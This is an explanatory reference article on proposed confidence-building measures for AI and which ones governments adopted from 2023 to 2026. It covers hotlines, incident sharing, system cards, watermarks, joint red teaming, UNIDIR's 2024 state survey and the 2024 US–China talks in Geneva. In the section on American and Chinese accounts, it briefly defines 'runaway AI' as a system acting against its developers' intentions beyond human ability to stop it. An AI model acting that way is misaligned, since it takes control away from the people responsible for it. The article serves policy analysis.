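# Which proposed AI confidence-building measures did governments adopt, 2023–2026?

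## Confidence-building measures and the lists proposed for AI

A confidence-building measure (CBM) is a step states take to reduce the risk of misreading one another without limiting their arms or capabilities. Hotlines between capitals are the best-known kind. Others include advance notice of military exercises and regular exchanges of information about forces and budgets. CBMs developed during the Cold War, when American and Soviet leaders both wanted to avoid starting a nuclear war by accident or misunderstanding.

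Lists of confidence-building measures (CBMs) for AI date from at least 2021, and researchers, AI companies and United Nations bodies have published several more since 2023. The measures are meant to reduce the risk that officers will trust a false output from an AI system, or that governments will mistake a malfunctioning drone for a deliberate attack or see a rival's rapid progress in AI as preparation for aggression. By December 2026, governments had adopted some but not all of the proposed measures.

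### Hotlines and notifications in the Cold War

In June 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a memorandum that created a direct link between their leaders. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 study by Ioana Puscas for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), describes the link as a wire telegraph circuit and a radiotelegraph circuit. The two governments used it during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973, among other occasions. The hotline let each leader ask the other what was happening before acting on a guess, without taking any missiles out of service.

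The Incidents at Sea Agreement followed in 1972. It regulated dangerous maneuvers and harassment between American and Soviet warships, gave the two navies ways to signal their movements, and provided for regular consultation. Many later proposals for military AI borrow from it.

The term "confidence-building measure" entered diplomatic language with the Helsinki Final Act of 1975. Thirty-five states agreed, on a voluntary basis, to exchange information about major military activities, notify one another of them and allow observers. A large exercise near a border can look like mobilization for an attack, and advance notice gives the neighboring state an innocent explanation that it can check against its own intelligence.

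CBMs have a mixed record. India and China agreed on several for their disputed Himalayan border, but these did not prevent the clashes of 2020. Both sides did mostly avoid firearms, in keeping with agreements of 1996 and 2005. In *AI and International Stability* (2021), published by the Washington think tank CNAS (Center for a New American Security), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre judge that this restraint probably lowered the death toll. Under the Biological Weapons Convention, states are supposed to declare their laboratories, disease outbreaks and vaccine plants on standard forms. Puscas calls the submissions scant and inconsistent, which she attributes partly to a lack of trained staff but more to a lack of willingness.

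### Arms control and verification

Horowitz and Scharre's CNAS report defines arms control as agreements to forgo researching, developing, producing, fielding or employing certain weapons, or certain features or uses of them. A CBM is meant to make each side's behavior easier to interpret without limiting what it builds. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) makes the same distinction and concludes that it may be too early for AI arms control but that CBMs are available now.

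Verification checks whether a state is keeping a promise, usually to stay within a limit. States often resist it. Lamberth and Scharre (2023), citing the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, explain that monitoring a state's compliance may also reveal weaknesses that the other side could exploit in an arms race or a war. Hotline calls and notifications carry less of this risk because the sender chooses what to reveal, but for the same reason the receiver may be unable to tell whether the message is true.

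In practice, the three overlap. The Stockholm Document of 1986 contained verifiable CBMs, and the Vienna Document of 1990 covered on-site inspections as well as annual exchanges of military information. A 1999 version of the Vienna Document also limited how many exercises with more than 40,000 troops or 900 battle tanks a state could hold within three calendar years. Puscas classes such provisions as "constraint" CBMs and observes that states have promoted them less often in multilateral talks than transparency or cooperation measures. Most of the AI catalogs deal mainly with information and communication, but a few of their items, such as a pledge to keep humans in control of nuclear launches, restrict what a military may do.

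### Military proposals from 2020 onward

The case for applying CBMs to AI came out of American security studies. *The Future of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (Horowitz, Kahn and Mahoney 2020) proposed them as one model for managing the risks of military competition in AI. The CNAS report and an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* both appeared on January 12, 2021. The article, *How Joe Biden can use confidence-building measures for military uses of AI* (Horowitz and Kahn 2021), argued that the incoming US administration could foster international cooperation to reduce the risk of inadvertent war while still pursuing American military leadership.

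Part of the concern was that machines might handle a tense encounter worse than people do. Skirmishes in disputed territory rarely grow into wars, because each side expects the other's commanders to be flexible and look for a way out. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Puscas, 2022), the paper that opened UNIDIR's work on the subject, contrasts this with AI, drawing on a second 2021 article by Horowitz and Kahn. Even without malfunctioning, an AI system may trigger an automatic response or make a decision far from what an experienced officer would have chosen.

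Horowitz and Scharre set out the most detailed early catalog of measures, as preliminary ideas that they did not specifically advocate. Its main proposal is an "international autonomous incidents agreement" modeled on the 1972 naval accord. States would agree on rules for how autonomous aircraft and vessels behave, share information about deployments in disputed areas, and settle questions between their militaries, possibly over a hotline. Rules about behavior are easier to monitor than limits on autonomy, because outsiders nearby can watch what a rival's drone does but cannot inspect its code.

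Even without an agreement, a state could announce that its autonomous ships will fire only if fired upon. This could be stable if every state adopted the same rule. Horowitz and Scharre also cite prize law as a historical reason for caution. It regulated how warships treated merchant vessels before the First World War, but submarines could not follow it without surfacing and exposing themselves to attack, and the attempt to hold them to it ended in unrestricted submarine warfare.

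They also suggest that militaries could mark autonomous systems with paint, lights or radio signals to show their degree of autonomy, although a rival would have to understand the marking correctly and believe it. Another of their suggestions is that states could declare some places, such as demilitarized zones or airliner routes, off limits to autonomous systems. But the most dangerous places tend to be disputed territory, where a government may fear that staying out weakens its claim.

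For nuclear weapons, the report proposes that nuclear powers agree to keep strict human control over every launch decision. This agreement would rule out a "dead hand", a system that retaliates automatically if an attack kills the national leadership. Horowitz and Scharre acknowledge that a state that fears a decapitating strike might want automatic retaliation as a deterrent, and without it might be quicker to fire on an ambiguous warning. They answer that cheating on the agreement would do the other parties little harm, since most states would sign only if it already matched their practice. By the same reasoning, the agreement would change little in how those states run their forces, and its value would be mainly reassurance.

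An incident over the Black Sea later showed where the proposed autonomous incidents agreement could apply. On March 14, 2023, a Russian fighter dumped fuel on an American drone, flew in front of it and struck it, and the drone was lost. According to Shugart's *Uncrewed but Confident* (2024), the maneuvers would have violated the Incidents at Sea agreement if the American aircraft had been crewed. CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024) develops CBMs for uncrewed systems in the Indo-Pacific in response to the same kind of gap in coverage. Miotto, in *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, starts from the European tradition and argues that states inside and outside the region could adapt its exchanges of military information to AI.

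### UNIDIR's risk study and the OpenAI–Berkeley workshop

UNIDIR planned its project in two phases, first mapping the risks and then discussing measures. Puscas's *AI and International Security*, published in October 2023, maps the risks. It contains a taxonomy meant as a basis for CBMs, but no catalog of measures. The short version, Puscas's *AI Risks Taxonomy* (2023), separates risks of the technology itself (safety failures, cyberattacks on AI systems and poor human-machine interaction) from risks to global security (miscalculation, escalation and weapons proliferation).

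This distinction affects which measure to choose. When US Patriot missile batteries hit friendly forces in the early 2000s, the causes were operators' excessive trust in the system and poorly designed interfaces, rather than a technical failure. Better training and testing address such problems. A hotline helps only afterward, when one government has to explain the incident to another.

By then a fuller catalog was already in print. In August 2023 OpenAI's Geopolitics Team and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab at the University of California published the proceedings of a joint workshop. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023), in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, deal with foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers train on vast amounts of data and adapt to many tasks. The 23 named authors came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Hugging Face,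 Berkeley and several research institutes. People from government attended the workshop, but none of the authors is listed under a government agency. The proceedings propose six measures:

- Crisis hotlines: rival governments keep a direct line on which they can ask whether a person or an AI system caused an escalation, and can make their red lines clear.
- Incident sharing: companies or states report accidents, near misses and unexpected model behavior to one another or to a common database, much as the aviation industry does.
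- Model, transparency and system cards: a developer publishes a document that explains what a model is for, where it fails and what testers found when they probed it for dangerous behavior.
- Content provenance and watermarks: developers attach a record of origin to AI-generated material or embed a detectable signal in it, so that a government can recognize a fake before reacting to it.
- Collaborative red teaming and table-top exercises: experts from several organizations or countries probe a model together for dangerous capabilities, or officials play through an imaginary crisis and compare their responses.
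- Dataset and evaluation sharing: laboratories exchange tests and examples of requests that a model should refuse, for instance about chemical or biological weapons, so that they can measure safety against common benchmarks.

Shoker and colleagues address both laboratories and governments, and say that either could carry out the measures. They reason that many CBMs will need more than diplomats because private companies build most foundation models. The proceedings do not assign each measure to an actor, but the measures differ in who can carry them out. For example, a company can publish a system card on its own authority, but a crisis hotline between rival militaries needs two governments.

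Several of the six had begun as industry practice. OpenAI had published a system card for GPT-4 in March 2023, and AI companies had promised the White House that they would work on provenance and watermarks. A document written for customers and regulators builds confidence between states only if a foreign government reads and believes it. Shoker and colleagues concede that system cards are hard for outsiders to verify, and that adversaries may have reasons to exaggerate or understate what their models can do. They recommend supporting the cards with joint red teaming, so that other parties can see some of the results directly.

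The participants also acknowledged problems with the other measures. A hotline call may go unanswered, as in February 2023, when China's military refused one from the US defense secretary, Lloyd Austin, after a Chinese balloon crossed the United States. For incident sharing, the participants could not settle which model behaviors would count as an incident or why a company or state would report one. Watermarks can be tampered with, and ordinary image compression can remove some of them. Governments may also prefer to keep the origin of AI-generated material unclear so that they can act without taking the blame. Export rules on weapons-related information restrict what laboratories may put into a shared dataset.

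The workshop also did not settle who would run the shared mechanisms. Suggestions ranged from new offices in existing agencies to an international institution. Two groups independently drew a comparison with the International Atomic Energy Agency, but the proceedings call that comparison potentially problematic.

One argument in the proceedings supports most of the catalog. Shoker and colleagues write that research into what a model can do is separate from research into how to keep it safe, so competitors can share safety work while keeping their performance research to themselves. For weapons, the CNAS report raises the concern that if states learn from one another how to test military AI well, their adversaries may field systems that have fewer accidents and also fight better. Safety is fairly easy to separate from performance when a chatbot refuses to explain nerve agents, but reliability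 is a large part of a targeting system's performance, so in that case the CNAS concern seems stronger than the argument for sharing.

### UNIDIR's 2024 list and the proposals of 2025–2026

The second phase of UNIDIR's project produced a "food for thought" list of ten entries, which Puscas offered as a basis for discussion and not as UNIDIR's position. UNIDIR also asked a group of states how acceptable they found the measures. The list covers AI in international security broadly and leans toward work that a UN body could organize. States could convene technical experts to agree on common definitions and standards for AI safety. They could publish, at a high level, how they review the legality of AI-enabled weapons, and share lessons on testing. Their militaries could meet at agreed intervals, such as annually, to compare doctrine and discuss scenarios that might lead to escalation.

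Other entries propose restraint. States could jointly declare which uses of AI they will avoid, or adopt a code of conduct for autonomous weapons with rules of the road and red lines. The remaining entries are national AI strategies, civilian research on AI safety, efforts against proliferation and deliberate misuse, and a UN group of governmental experts on CBMs for AI. The ten entries do not include a crisis hotline. Incident reporting has no entry of its own, but the list mentions it as a subject on which scientists from different countries could share best practices, and the accompanying text gives it as an example of a narrow measure that could lead to wider cooperation.

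More recent proposals concentrate on the United States and China. The fullest is *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank. In the proposed dialogue, the two countries would develop shared definitions of AI risks and incidents, exchange information routinely, set procedures for notifying each other of incidents, and review incidents afterward. The definitions bear on the question the 2023 workshop left open, since two governments can hardly notify each other of incidents until they agree on what an incident is. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by an IAPS author, presents a lightweight but formal notification mechanism as a relatively achievable goal.

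Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends frequent contact between technical experts in key government agencies. It warns against treating this contact as a negotiation in which the two sides trade concessions. A Chinese proposal, from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), names misuse by nonstate actors as perhaps the most promising area for early cooperation and suggests confidence-building measures to reduce AI-enabled cyber incidents.

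Shared testing is hard because the United States and China test for different things. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) reports that both countries emphasize evaluating AI systems, but that Chinese evaluations focus less on capabilities relevant to national security and more on controlling politically sensitive content.

Other authors want CBMs to lead to limits on AI itself. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a staged plan that puts secure communication channels between senior officials, information exchanges and joint declarations on safe development before any commitments or limits. *The Closing Window* (2026) proposes that states tell one another where their major AI data centers are and what their unreleased systems can do. It argues that these exchanges would lay the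 diplomatic groundwork for later verification and help each state judge whether a rival is approaching catastrophically dangerous AI. Of the measures in the catalogs, this one comes closest to the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe, because a rival could also use a list of data centers to choose targets.

### Twelve measures

The catalogs overlap heavily, and twelve measures cover most of what they propose for governments. Items 1 to 6 are the measures from the OpenAI–Berkeley workshop, and the others come from the military proposals, UNIDIR's 2024 list and the catalogs of 2025–2026. The list omits national AI strategies, funding for civilian research and domestic steps against proliferation because a state can pursue them without telling another state anything. It also omits talks among scholars because they commit no government. Items 9 and 11, and parts of item 10, restrain how militaries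 use AI, so they are borderline CBMs.

1. Crisis hotline: governments keep a direct line for emergencies in which AI may have played a part.
2. Incident sharing: states or companies notify one another of serious AI accidents, near misses and unexpected model behavior.
3. Model documentation: developers publish model cards, system cards or transparency reports.
4. Content provenance and watermarks: developers and governments make AI-generated material recognizable.
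5. Joint exercises: experts from different countries test models together, or officials rehearse a crisis.
6. Dataset and evaluation sharing: laboratories or governments exchange safety tests, methods and results.
7. Regular official dialogue: diplomats, technical officials or military officers meet on a schedule to discuss AI risks and doctrine.
8. Shared definitions and statements of risk: states agree on terms and on which dangers they take seriously.
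9. Human control of nuclear launch: nuclear powers pledge that people, and not AI, will decide on the use of nuclear weapons.
10. Principles for military AI: states adopt a code of conduct and disclose how they test AI-enabled weapons and review their legality.
11. Rules of the road for autonomous systems: militaries agree on how uncrewed craft behave near one another, how to mark them and where not to send them.
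12. Disclosure of computing sites and internal capabilities: states tell one another where their major AI data centers are and what their unreleased systems can do.

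## How adoption is judged, and what states said they would accept

A government can praise the idea of a hotline in a declaration, commit to building one, staff it, or answer it in a crisis. Any of these could be called adoption, but governments can't send warnings over a hotline that exists only in a declaration. The five-level scale below distinguishes these stages. It was created for this reference and is not an established standard.

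- Not taken up: the governments concerned have not endorsed the measure, even if researchers or one of the governments have proposed it.
- Stated: governments name the measure in a declaration, without committing to set anything up.
- Agreed: both or all sides commit to set it up.
- Working: the measure exists and has staff.
- Used: there is evidence that it has done its job, such as a warning that one government sent over a hotline during a real incident.

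The levels fit hotlines and dialogues better than pledges. A pledge to keep humans in control of nuclear launches needs no office to run it, and the closest it could come to "working" would be a change in military orders or doctrine that other states can observe.

A measure's level of adoption also depends on which states are involved. Allies may run a joint testing program while rivals have never discussed one, so the same measure can be at two levels at once. It therefore matters whether a measure connects rivals, allies, or nearly all states, or whether one state acts alone through domestic law. A law that makes companies publish safety reports may inform foreign governments, but it commits only the state that passed it.

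The closest published parallel is a cybersecurity study, Pleil's *The State of Cyber Confidence-Building Measures* (2025), which distinguishes agreeing on a measure's wording (formulation) from acting on it (implementation). It rates measures as not implemented, implemented but not widely, or widely implemented, and sets aside those with too little public data. These ratings depend mostly on how many states take part, whereas the five levels track how far a measure has progressed.

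The two scales can give different impressions of the same measure. In 2013 the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), whose members include the United States and Russia, agreed on consultations for when one state suspects another of a cyber incident. Germany and Switzerland led the work on procedures, and member states rehearsed them in 2024 and 2025. Pleil rates the measure as widely implemented. No state had yet invoked it in a real case, so on the five-level scale it is working but not used.

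### A hotline without a named office

A two-sided measure is rated "not taken up" while it is only one side's proposal. One example is the channel through which the United States and China would warn each other of serious AI incidents, which was still an American proposal on September 21, 2026, according to ABC News' *Bessent: US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China* (2026).

Later that week, around a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the two governments agreed to establish the channel (*US, China agree on AI incident channel*, 2026). This moved the channel's rating directly to "agreed". The rating is based on an announced commitment rather than a signed text, because the summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026).

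On November 17, public statements still did not identify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*. Without a known office at each end, nobody outside the two governments can tell whether a warning would reach anyone. So the two rivals had agreed on the channel by then, but it was not yet working.

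Earlier arrangements between the United States and Russia had the kind of detail that is missing. They included a direct voice line between the US Cybersecurity Coordinator and the Deputy Secretary of Russia's Security Council, and a link between the two countries' computer emergency teams. Pleil dates their end to Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2014. Because a measure's rating can fall as well as rise, every rating needs a date.

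Ratings can also be too low because bilateral CBMs are typically confidential, as Pleil notes. Two governments could use a hotline without anyone else learning of it.

### Whether a catalog caused the measure

A government may do what a catalog recommends for reasons of its own. Pleil calls an action explicit implementation if the state links it to a CBM, and implicit implementation if it serves the same goal but the state took it for other reasons. For example, a state may write a national cybersecurity strategy mainly to protect its own networks. Puscas, in the 2024 UNIDIR study, describes national strategies for military AI as early CBMs in effect, although governments did not necessarily present them that way. Pleil warns that counting every implicit case would exaggerate what CBMs have achieved. The five levels classify what governments did, regardless of motive.

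A government measure's resemblance to a published proposal is weak evidence that the proposal influenced it, because governments and researchers draw on the same precedents. An official who wants a hotline for AI can take the idea from the Moscow–Washington hotline of 1963. The evidence would be stronger if an official cited the proposal, an author went on to work on the policy, or an official text repeated a catalog's distinctive wording.

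Public citations are rare. One is in "Pathways to Action", the outcome document of the 2026 summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). More than 40 states signed the document, which refers to a report by the Global Commission on REAIM, according to the commission's own account in HCSS's *GC REAIM at the REAIM 2026 Summit*. However, the commission was part of the summit process, and the reference does not show which of the commission's recommendations changed what states agreed to.

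Research institutes have good reason to publicize their influence when they can document it. UNIDIR's *Report of the Director of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research* (2025), which covers 2024, gives two examples from conventional arms control. The outcome document of a UN conference on small arms reflected the institute's recommendations. Romania, as president of an Arms Trade Treaty conference, used UNIDIR research for a working paper, and the conference advanced all of the paper's recommendations. The report also mentions the institute's work on CBMs for AI, but it names no government that took up a measure. UNIDIR had published its list only in 2024, so governments may not have had time to act on it.

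Michael Horowitz, who co-wrote the 2021 CNAS catalog, joined the US Defense Department in 2022 to work on emerging technologies. American officials therefore probably knew of the proposals, but his move does not show that they based any decision on them. The author list of the 2023 workshop proceedings by Shoker and colleagues shows no similar link to government.

Copied wording is hard to identify because texts in this field share so much vocabulary. States negotiating over autonomous weapons agreed in 2019 that humans must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons systems. Similar language in a later declaration could have come from that text, from a catalog or from neither.

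### UNIDIR's survey of May 2024

At the end of May 2024, UNIDIR held a closed workshop where it asked delegates from selected UN member states in every regional group what their states would accept. Puscas does not name the states or give the number of people who answered, and UNIDIR's summary of the project also gives no count. Readers therefore cannot tell from the published results whether the United States or China took part.

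The delegates scored UNIDIR's ten suggested measures from 1 (none) to 4 (high) on "acceptability", meaning political acceptance and feasibility, and on "impact", meaning the expected positive effect. Six of the measures came in two versions, which made 16 options. The table lists their average scores, from most to least acceptable.

| Option | Acceptability | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Commit publicly to writing a national AI strategy | 3.7 | 3.3 |
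| Share best practices for writing such strategies | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| Raise awareness of AI misuse across disarmament bodies | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| Promote unofficial exchanges among scientists | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Publish best practices for testing AI | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Hold regular military talks on scenarios that could escalate | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Hold military talks on uses of AI outside weapons | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| Train experts who review the legality of weapons | 3.3 | 3.4 |
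| Strengthen domestic controls against proliferation | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Support civilian AI safety research at home | 3.3 | 2.8 |
| Agree on principles or limits for high-risk uses of AI | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| Hold expert talks on safety terms and standards | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| Publish how the state reviews the legality of AI weapons | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Adopt a code of conduct for autonomous weapons | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Create a new international mechanism for AI safety | 2.8 | 3.1 |
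| Create a UN group of governmental experts on CBMs for AI | 2.5 | 2.7 |

Most options scored at least 3, or "moderate", on both questions. The two scores differed most for measures that required either very little or quite a lot of a government. National strategies were the most acceptable option but scored 0.4 points lower on impact than on acceptability. Puscas suggests that they are politically easy for governments to adopt and do less to build confidence among other states. Civilian safety research at home had the widest gap, at half a point. Agreed principles or limits for high-risk uses showed the reverse pattern, with the highest impact score but only middling acceptability. Puscas attributes this to the commitment involved, since such an agreement could be a politically binding document.

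Regular military talks did well on both questions. They also deal with high-risk uses, but they require only that officers meet and exchange views.

Delegates were somewhat more willing to help train legal reviewers than to publish their own governments' review procedures. An older dispute may have reduced support for the code of conduct for autonomous weapons. Some states want a binding treaty on these weapons and insist that CBMs must not replace it, so promoting a voluntary code could weaken their position.

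The proposed UN expert group scored lowest on both scales. Some states may have feared duplicating existing talks, and small delegations struggle to staff additional meetings. One view at the workshop was that states should avoid "the proliferation of non-proliferation discussions". The averages were low, but several respondents gave high scores to new international mechanisms.

### What delegates said at the workshop

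Delegates spoke more favorably of CBMs in general than the scores for particular institutions suggest. They valued the flexibility of CBMs and thought that talks could begin before any regulation of the technology. Some raised incident reporting, or a way to signal unexpected system behavior, as possible forms of cooperation, and these were the workshop ideas closest to the later US–China channel.

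Some delegates objected that AI has no agreed definition and is not a single technology. Others answered that states had developed CBMs for outer space without defining a space weapon.

Participants also debated where to negotiate. Cyber CBMs had worked well in regional organizations, and some participants questioned whether the United Nations should be the main forum, since selected states were already leading several AI initiatives. Supporters of UN-wide talks replied that small groups would settle on local standards that would be impossible to broaden later, and that malicious actors could move to countries without constraints. Participants also recalled that adversaries had commonly agreed on CBMs, either bilaterally or at the United Nations.

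Several delegates wanted help for countries that do not develop advanced AI, so that these countries could join the talks and carry out any resulting measures. Others worried that a discussion of CBMs would dwell on risks and neglect benefits such as better protection of civilians in war. Some delegates also supported involving industry, because the same AI systems serve civilian and military purposes.

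Puscas concludes that states broadly want to pursue CBMs and differ mainly over how far to commit. Some delegates said most of the measures were desirable in theory, but their answers reflected what seemed feasible at the time.

### What the survey predicts

If governments first adopt the measures they call acceptable, they will probably start by writing national strategies, sharing testing practices, supporting scientific exchanges and cooperating against misuse. Joint limits, codes of conduct and new UN bodies would come later. If expected impact matters more to them, they will probably agree early on limits on dangerous uses. A joint statement by rivals that restricts AI in one military field would therefore be evidence against the prediction based on acceptability. Regular military talks rank high on both acceptability and expected impact, so their absence between rivals would be the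 hardest result to explain from the survey.

Only events after the workshop can test these predictions. That excludes the first AI summit and the first declarations on military AI, which date from 2023, and the US–China talks in Geneva. The survey also didn't cover measures missing from UNIDIR's list, such as crisis hotlines, model documentation, watermarks and the disclosure of data centers, and it had no question specifically about nuclear launch decisions.

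UNIDIR surveyed a small group that it had invited to one workshop. Puscas calls the results illustrative and acknowledges that a larger group might have answered differently. The average scores of many options differ by only 0.1 points. In a group of ten, one person changing a score from 3 to 4 would move the average by that much, so the broad contrasts deserve more weight than the exact ranking. The delegates' answers also committed their governments to nothing, and a government may refuse in a negotiation what its delegate called acceptable in private.

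The United Nations' *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2025), a larger record of government views, supports the survey on at least one point. It compiles written submissions from 31 states, including China and Russia, and from the European Union. It includes CBMs among the suggested priorities for future dialogue, but the states disagreed over whether to create a dedicated UN process. The General Assembly then settled on informal exchanges in 2026. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin's *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2026) describes many of the 2025 discussions as exploratory and focused more on terms and risks than on concrete measures.

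These multilateral sources are less informative about the United States. It was not among the 31 states in the UN compilation, and it did not attend the informal exchange in Geneva in June 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (2026). A US–China hotline needs only those two governments' consent, and an average across many states is a poor guide to what either will accept.

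## The US–China talks in Geneva, May 2024

Of the twelve measures, the first that the United States and China tried bilaterally was an official dialogue on AI (item 7). Their officials met in Geneva on May 14, 2024, but issued no joint text and set no date for another meeting. The two governments later agreed in principle to a second round but never held it, and more than two years passed before official AI talks resumed.

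### From Woodside to Geneva

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold the talks when they met at Woodside, near San Francisco, in November 2023. Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks* lists the AI dialogue among the summit's three main goals, along with military contacts and fentanyl.

The leaders' public commitment was modest. The White House said they "affirmed the need to convene" government experts to address the risks of advanced AI. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, a *Los Angeles Times* report of May 2026, gives a more ambitious account, in which Xi and his foreign minister, Wang Yi, seemed convinced that the two countries needed an emergency channel for AI. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that the Chinese leaders had authorized the effort but saw it as a long-term process and felt much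 less urgency than the Americans. Neither government announced a hotline.

According to the Reuters article *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks* (Martina and Hunnicutt), US Secretary of State Antony Blinken and Wang agreed in April 2024 to hold a first formal meeting, which left a few weeks to prepare.

On a press call before the meeting, an American official said the talks would be an exchange of views on technical risks, without "any particular deliverables" (Nextgov, *US, China to meet on AI risks*, 2024). The officials ruled out joint research and said that US technology protection policies, which include export controls on advanced chips, were not open to negotiation. An official quoted by the South China Morning Post (2024) also said that other countries would find the American approach to AI safety more credible if they saw Washington engaging seriously with Beijing.

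The two governments announced different agendas. The White House (2024) said they would discuss how each understands and addresses the risks of advanced AI systems. The Chinese foreign ministry, in Xinhua's *China, U.S. to hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), said both sides had agreed to discuss technological risks, global governance and "other issues of respective concern". The last item left room for China to raise export controls.

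### The delegations

About nine officials from each side talked for seven hours in a Geneva hotel, according to The Japan Times (2024). Tarun Chhabra, the senior director for technology at the White House National Security Council, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology, led the Americans. The other American officials came from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, co-chaired the meeting. Neither government listed its defense ministry among the participants.

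Several later accounts describe the delegations as mismatched. In the Brookings commentary on US–China cooperation, Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander contrast an American team of technical experts with a Chinese team of political and foreign-policy officials. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment writes in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026) that the Americans wanted a detailed discussion of extreme risks, while the Chinese foreign-policy experts wanted relief from export controls. The criticism dates back to at least June 2024, when the journalist Ellen Nakashima told Chhabra on stage that his Chinese counterpart neither ran AI policy nor knew the subject as well as he did.

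Four of the six Chinese bodies at the talks dealt mainly with domestic or technical policy, which makes the contrast less sharp. They were the science ministry, the economic planning commission, the industry ministry and the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates generative AI. The other two were the foreign ministry and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. The governments did not publish how many people each agency sent or what those people knew about AI.

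The evidence for a mismatch is stronger among the delegations' leaders. *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, from the technology policy newsletter Geopolitechs, notes that the North America department of China's foreign ministry led the talks instead of the officials who usually negotiate on AI governance, with other agencies in supporting roles. It infers that Beijing saw the dialogue partly as a way to stabilize relations, much like earlier climate talks, while Washington wanted a specialized channel for managing risk.

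### The two readouts

The governments published separate summaries. The table compares the White House (2024) statement of May 15 with the Chinese foreign ministry's readout, as translated by Geopolitechs.

| Subject | US readout | Chinese readout |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | "Candid and constructive" | In-depth, professional and constructive |
| Topics | Each side's approach to AI safety and risk management | AI risks, global governance and other issues of mutual concern |
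| Global rules | Continue building consensus on safe, secure and trustworthy AI | A leading role for the United Nations, and widely accepted standards |
| Complaint | Misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" | US "restrictions and pressure" on AI |
| Next steps | Keep lines of communication open | Carry out what the leaders agreed near San Francisco |

Each government omitted the other's complaint from its summary. The Chinese readout reports that both sides recognized AI's opportunities and risks and reaffirmed what their leaders had agreed. The American statement describes only the United States as wanting open communication. Neither mentions nuclear weapons, incident warnings or a second meeting.

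The American complaint about "misuse" was vague, but Geopolitechs suggests that it probably referred to surveillance, disinformation and human rights abuses. Before the meeting, a US official told reporters that China's rapid deployment of AI in civilian, military and national security work often undermined the security of the United States and its allies.

China's complaint was easier to interpret. The United States had restricted sales of high-end AI chips to China since October 2022 and had tightened the rules several times. At the Council on Foreign Relations event where Nakashima questioned him, Chhabra defended the policy by arguing that China's military and intelligence services would quickly take up any advances the chips made possible (*China Strategy Initiative Launch Event*, 2024). Just before the Geneva meeting, Reuters reported that the administration also planned to protect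 the proprietary models behind popular chatbots from countries such as China. The United States was therefore asking China to discuss the safety of advanced AI while preparing to limit China's access to it further.

One possible bargain was "chips for safety", in which the United States would relax its export controls in return for stronger Chinese safety commitments. Singer says the idea was rejected in 2024 and argues that it should be rejected again. Without such a bargain, the Chinese delegation was unlikely to get what it most wanted from the meeting.

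### American and Chinese accounts

Four people who attended the meeting gave the harshest account of it to the *Los Angeles Times* two years later. They said that the Americans arrived with high hopes, but that the Chinese delegates dismissed concerns about runaway AI as academic and soon turned to export controls. Runaway AI, or loss of control, means an AI system acts against its developers' intentions and people can no longer stop it.

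Sullivan gave two explanations. He said Chinese officials tend to see any American proposal to restrict a technology as a trap. He also said they were less focused than Americans on building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can, so extreme risks from such systems seemed abstract to them. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the talks, doubts that China was so uninterested and attributes its lag to a shortage of computing power.

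Chhabra's remarks in June 2024 partly support the four attendees' account. He said that Americans sometimes heard from China that the West was in a position to worry about safety while China concentrated on putting AI to use. But he had just declined to describe private diplomatic talks, so he may not have meant Geneva. The "high hopes" are harder to reconcile with the press call, on which officials had promised no results. The officials may have hoped for more than they said in public, or the attendees may have remembered the meeting as more disappointing than it was.

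Xu and Yang's *Talks open window for cooperation* (2024), in the state-run *China Daily*, reported that experts saw the Geneva talks as a positive sign. *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024), in the *Global Times*, cited experts who said that China was open to cooperation and that American "hegemony" was undermining it.

Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS at Tsinghua University, gives nearly the opposite of the American account. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), she writes that Beijing has consistently asked for substantive technical engagement instead of politicized discussions. She also acknowledges that Beijing had not publicly set out specific objectives for the renewed dialogue of 2026.

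Cai Cuihong of Fudan University suggests another reason for Chinese resistance. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter from the AI safety organization Concordia AI, summarizes her view that China would not accept risk frameworks that the United States had defined alone. She also warned against using AI security to justify restrictions on civilian AI and scientific exchange. A Chinese official could hold these views and still take loss of control seriously.

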